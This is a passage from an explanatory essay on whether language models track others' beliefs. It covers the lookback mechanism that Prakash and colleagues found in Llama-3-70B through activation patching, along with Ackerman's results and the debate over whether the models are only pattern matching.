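That description gives the model too much credit for representing others' beliefs. The prompt states what James believes, so the model has nothing to infer, and an attention head that copies whatever follows "believes" would be enough. Pythia-1B was also one of the models that stayed at chance on the stories about David and Marta. It could repeat a belief stated in the text but could not infer one from what each character had seen. Inferring beliefs may depend on the ability to repeat them, but it appeared much later and only in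 larger models with more training.

Even strong models can fail to repeat a belief stated in the prompt. In a separate multiple-choice test, GPT-5.4 always gave the right fact but gave the attributed belief only 49% of the time. This is more likely because models have learned to correct false statements about the world than because GPT-5.4 missed the stated belief. That tendency doesn't interfere in a Sally–Anne story, because a model can't work out from general knowledge where Sally's marble is.

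### Looking up what Bob believes

The most detailed account of how a model keeps track of several people comes from Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They studied three models that handled simple stories reliably, chiefly Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither container is see-through. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer like this:

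1. It marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and "beer" are each first, while Carla, the cup and "coffee" are second.
2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of the marks for Bob and the bottle alongside the mark for the drink. At "coffee" it does the same with the marks for Carla and the cup.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their marks to the end of the prompt, where the answer will go.
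4. Attention heads there look back for a drink stored with matching marks. They find one and bring back its mark, "first drink".
5. Later heads use this mark to look back a second time and bring back the word "beer".

The model stores one copy of a mark with a piece of information and keeps another copy, which it later uses to find that information. Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

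Prakash and colleagues tested this account by copying activity from one run of the model into another. Suppose the model is asked what Carla believes is in the cup, and the answer in the original story is "coffee". In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob follows with a different drink, so the answer is "tea". The researchers copied the model's internal activity at the last token of the second story into the same place while the model was processing the original story. If that activity contained the answer itself, the model should output "tea". If it contained only the mark "first drink", the model should retrieve the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

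Copying activity from a layer between the 34th and the 52nd made the model output "beer", while copying it from a layer after the 56th made it output "tea". So the middle layers hold the ticket, and the later ones hold the drink. This is much stronger evidence than a pattern that correlates with beliefs, because changing the record changed the answer as the account predicted.

Some stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions," which means Bob should also have a belief about her cup. Prakash and colleagues found that the model creates two matching markers, one at this sentence and one at the question and answer, and uses them to bring information about Carla into its answer about Bob. When they copied the model's internal activity from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he couldn't, the model answered as though Bob had watched. In the early layers, they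 only had to copy the activity at the sentence about who could see, and in the late layers only the activity at the question and answer. In the layers between, they had to copy both together, as one would expect if each held one of the two markers.

Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in a larger Llama model and in the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. They saw signs of it when the model read BigToM, a collection of more natural stories that include false beliefs, although the model stored the marks differently there. The mechanism has limits, however. In stories with three characters, all three models did well when no character could see another, but none was consistently right when some characters could see others.

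In the stories without observation, the question of what Bob believes is in the bottle always has the same answer as the question of what he put there. A record of what he put there is very close to one of Apperly and Butterfill's registrations, like the hand-coded robot's entry for Sally. A character who hasn't seen something has no belief about it, so the right answer is "unknown". That makes these stories easier than the Sally–Anne task, where Sally has a false belief.

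The prompt also stated that characters form a belief only when they do something themselves or can observe it being done. This is very like the rule that the engineers wrote for the hand-coded robot, but the researchers wrote it in English, and the model applied it using machinery that nobody programmed. The experiments don't show that the model would have followed the same rule without instructions. The robot also updates Sally's record as soon as the marble moves, whereas the model seems to store who did what and wait until somebody asks before combining this with who could see.

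### Is it only pattern matching?

If pattern matching means only picking up regularities from data, then every trained network does it, and so does a child who notices that people look for things where they left them. The criticism that a language model is only matching patterns is more interesting when it specifies the pattern, because we can then predict which mistakes the model will make. For instance, the model may have memorised the answer, or may rely on some feature of the text that usually goes with the right answer.

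For the largest Olmo2 model, the criticism is largely right. If the model favours the first location after the word "thinks", as suggested, it should be wrong about Marta, and it was. Its success at predicting David's false belief when the sentence contains "thinks" is therefore poor evidence that it works out what he believes.

Ackerman's results allow a similar test of more recent models. A model that told its teammate the answer whenever the teammate had left the room would do very well at distinguishing a teammate who missed a change from one who saw everything, because only the first left. It would be right only half the time at distinguishing a false belief from a true one, because the teammate left in both cases. Models without written reasoning averaged 89.3% on the first distinction and 64.3% on the second, so many of them probably rely on something like this rule.

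It can't be the whole explanation, though. Ackerman lengthened some of the stories with irrelevant events, and this had little effect on models that had succeeded without written reasoning. These models did worse when the added events changed what people knew or believed, so that a teammate's belief became false and then true again. That is hard to explain if the models were reacting to the general look of a story, but it makes sense if they were tracking beliefs and sometimes losing track. Ackerman considers this evidence only suggestive.

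With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at both kinds of scenario, so the rule about leaving the room can't explain their success. A critic may say that the model is now only reacting to its own text, which restates who saw what until it triggers a memorised response. Ackerman doesn't rule this out. But a person who does long division on paper also depends on what she has already written, and we don't conclude that she can't divide. It matters whether each step follows from the one before and leads to the answer. Models acted much better when they had one of Ackerman's plain lists of who knew what, which is some evidence that the steps do this.

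A defender can add that people make mistakes about minds too. Three-year-olds point to the box, and adults are sometimes misled by their own knowledge. Wang and colleagues compare Pythia's errors with this kind of interference. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that a single failure proves a model has no theory of mind. It is less helpful in explaining the mistake about Marta, because it would be strange for an adult to conclude that she had forgotten where she put the wine just because a sentence contained the word "thinks".

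The lookback experiments provide the most direct evidence against memorisation. The model said "beer" when the answer was "coffee" in one story and "tea" in the other. A model that had memorised the answers to such stories would be unlikely to do this, whereas this model did so because it had looked something up. A sceptic can still say that looking up who did what is a behaviour rule and not yet a thought about anyone's mind.

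Prakash and colleagues changed the model's record and observed its answers to questions about belief, but they didn't test whether the change also affected the model's actions. Researchers could combine their method with Ackerman's game by altering only the record of what a teammate saw. If the model then gave a different answer about the teammate's belief and also stopped passing and told the teammate about the ball, one internal state would be responsible for both. Models that couldn't write out their reasoning often answered correctly and then acted badly, so in many of them the alteration may well change only the answer.
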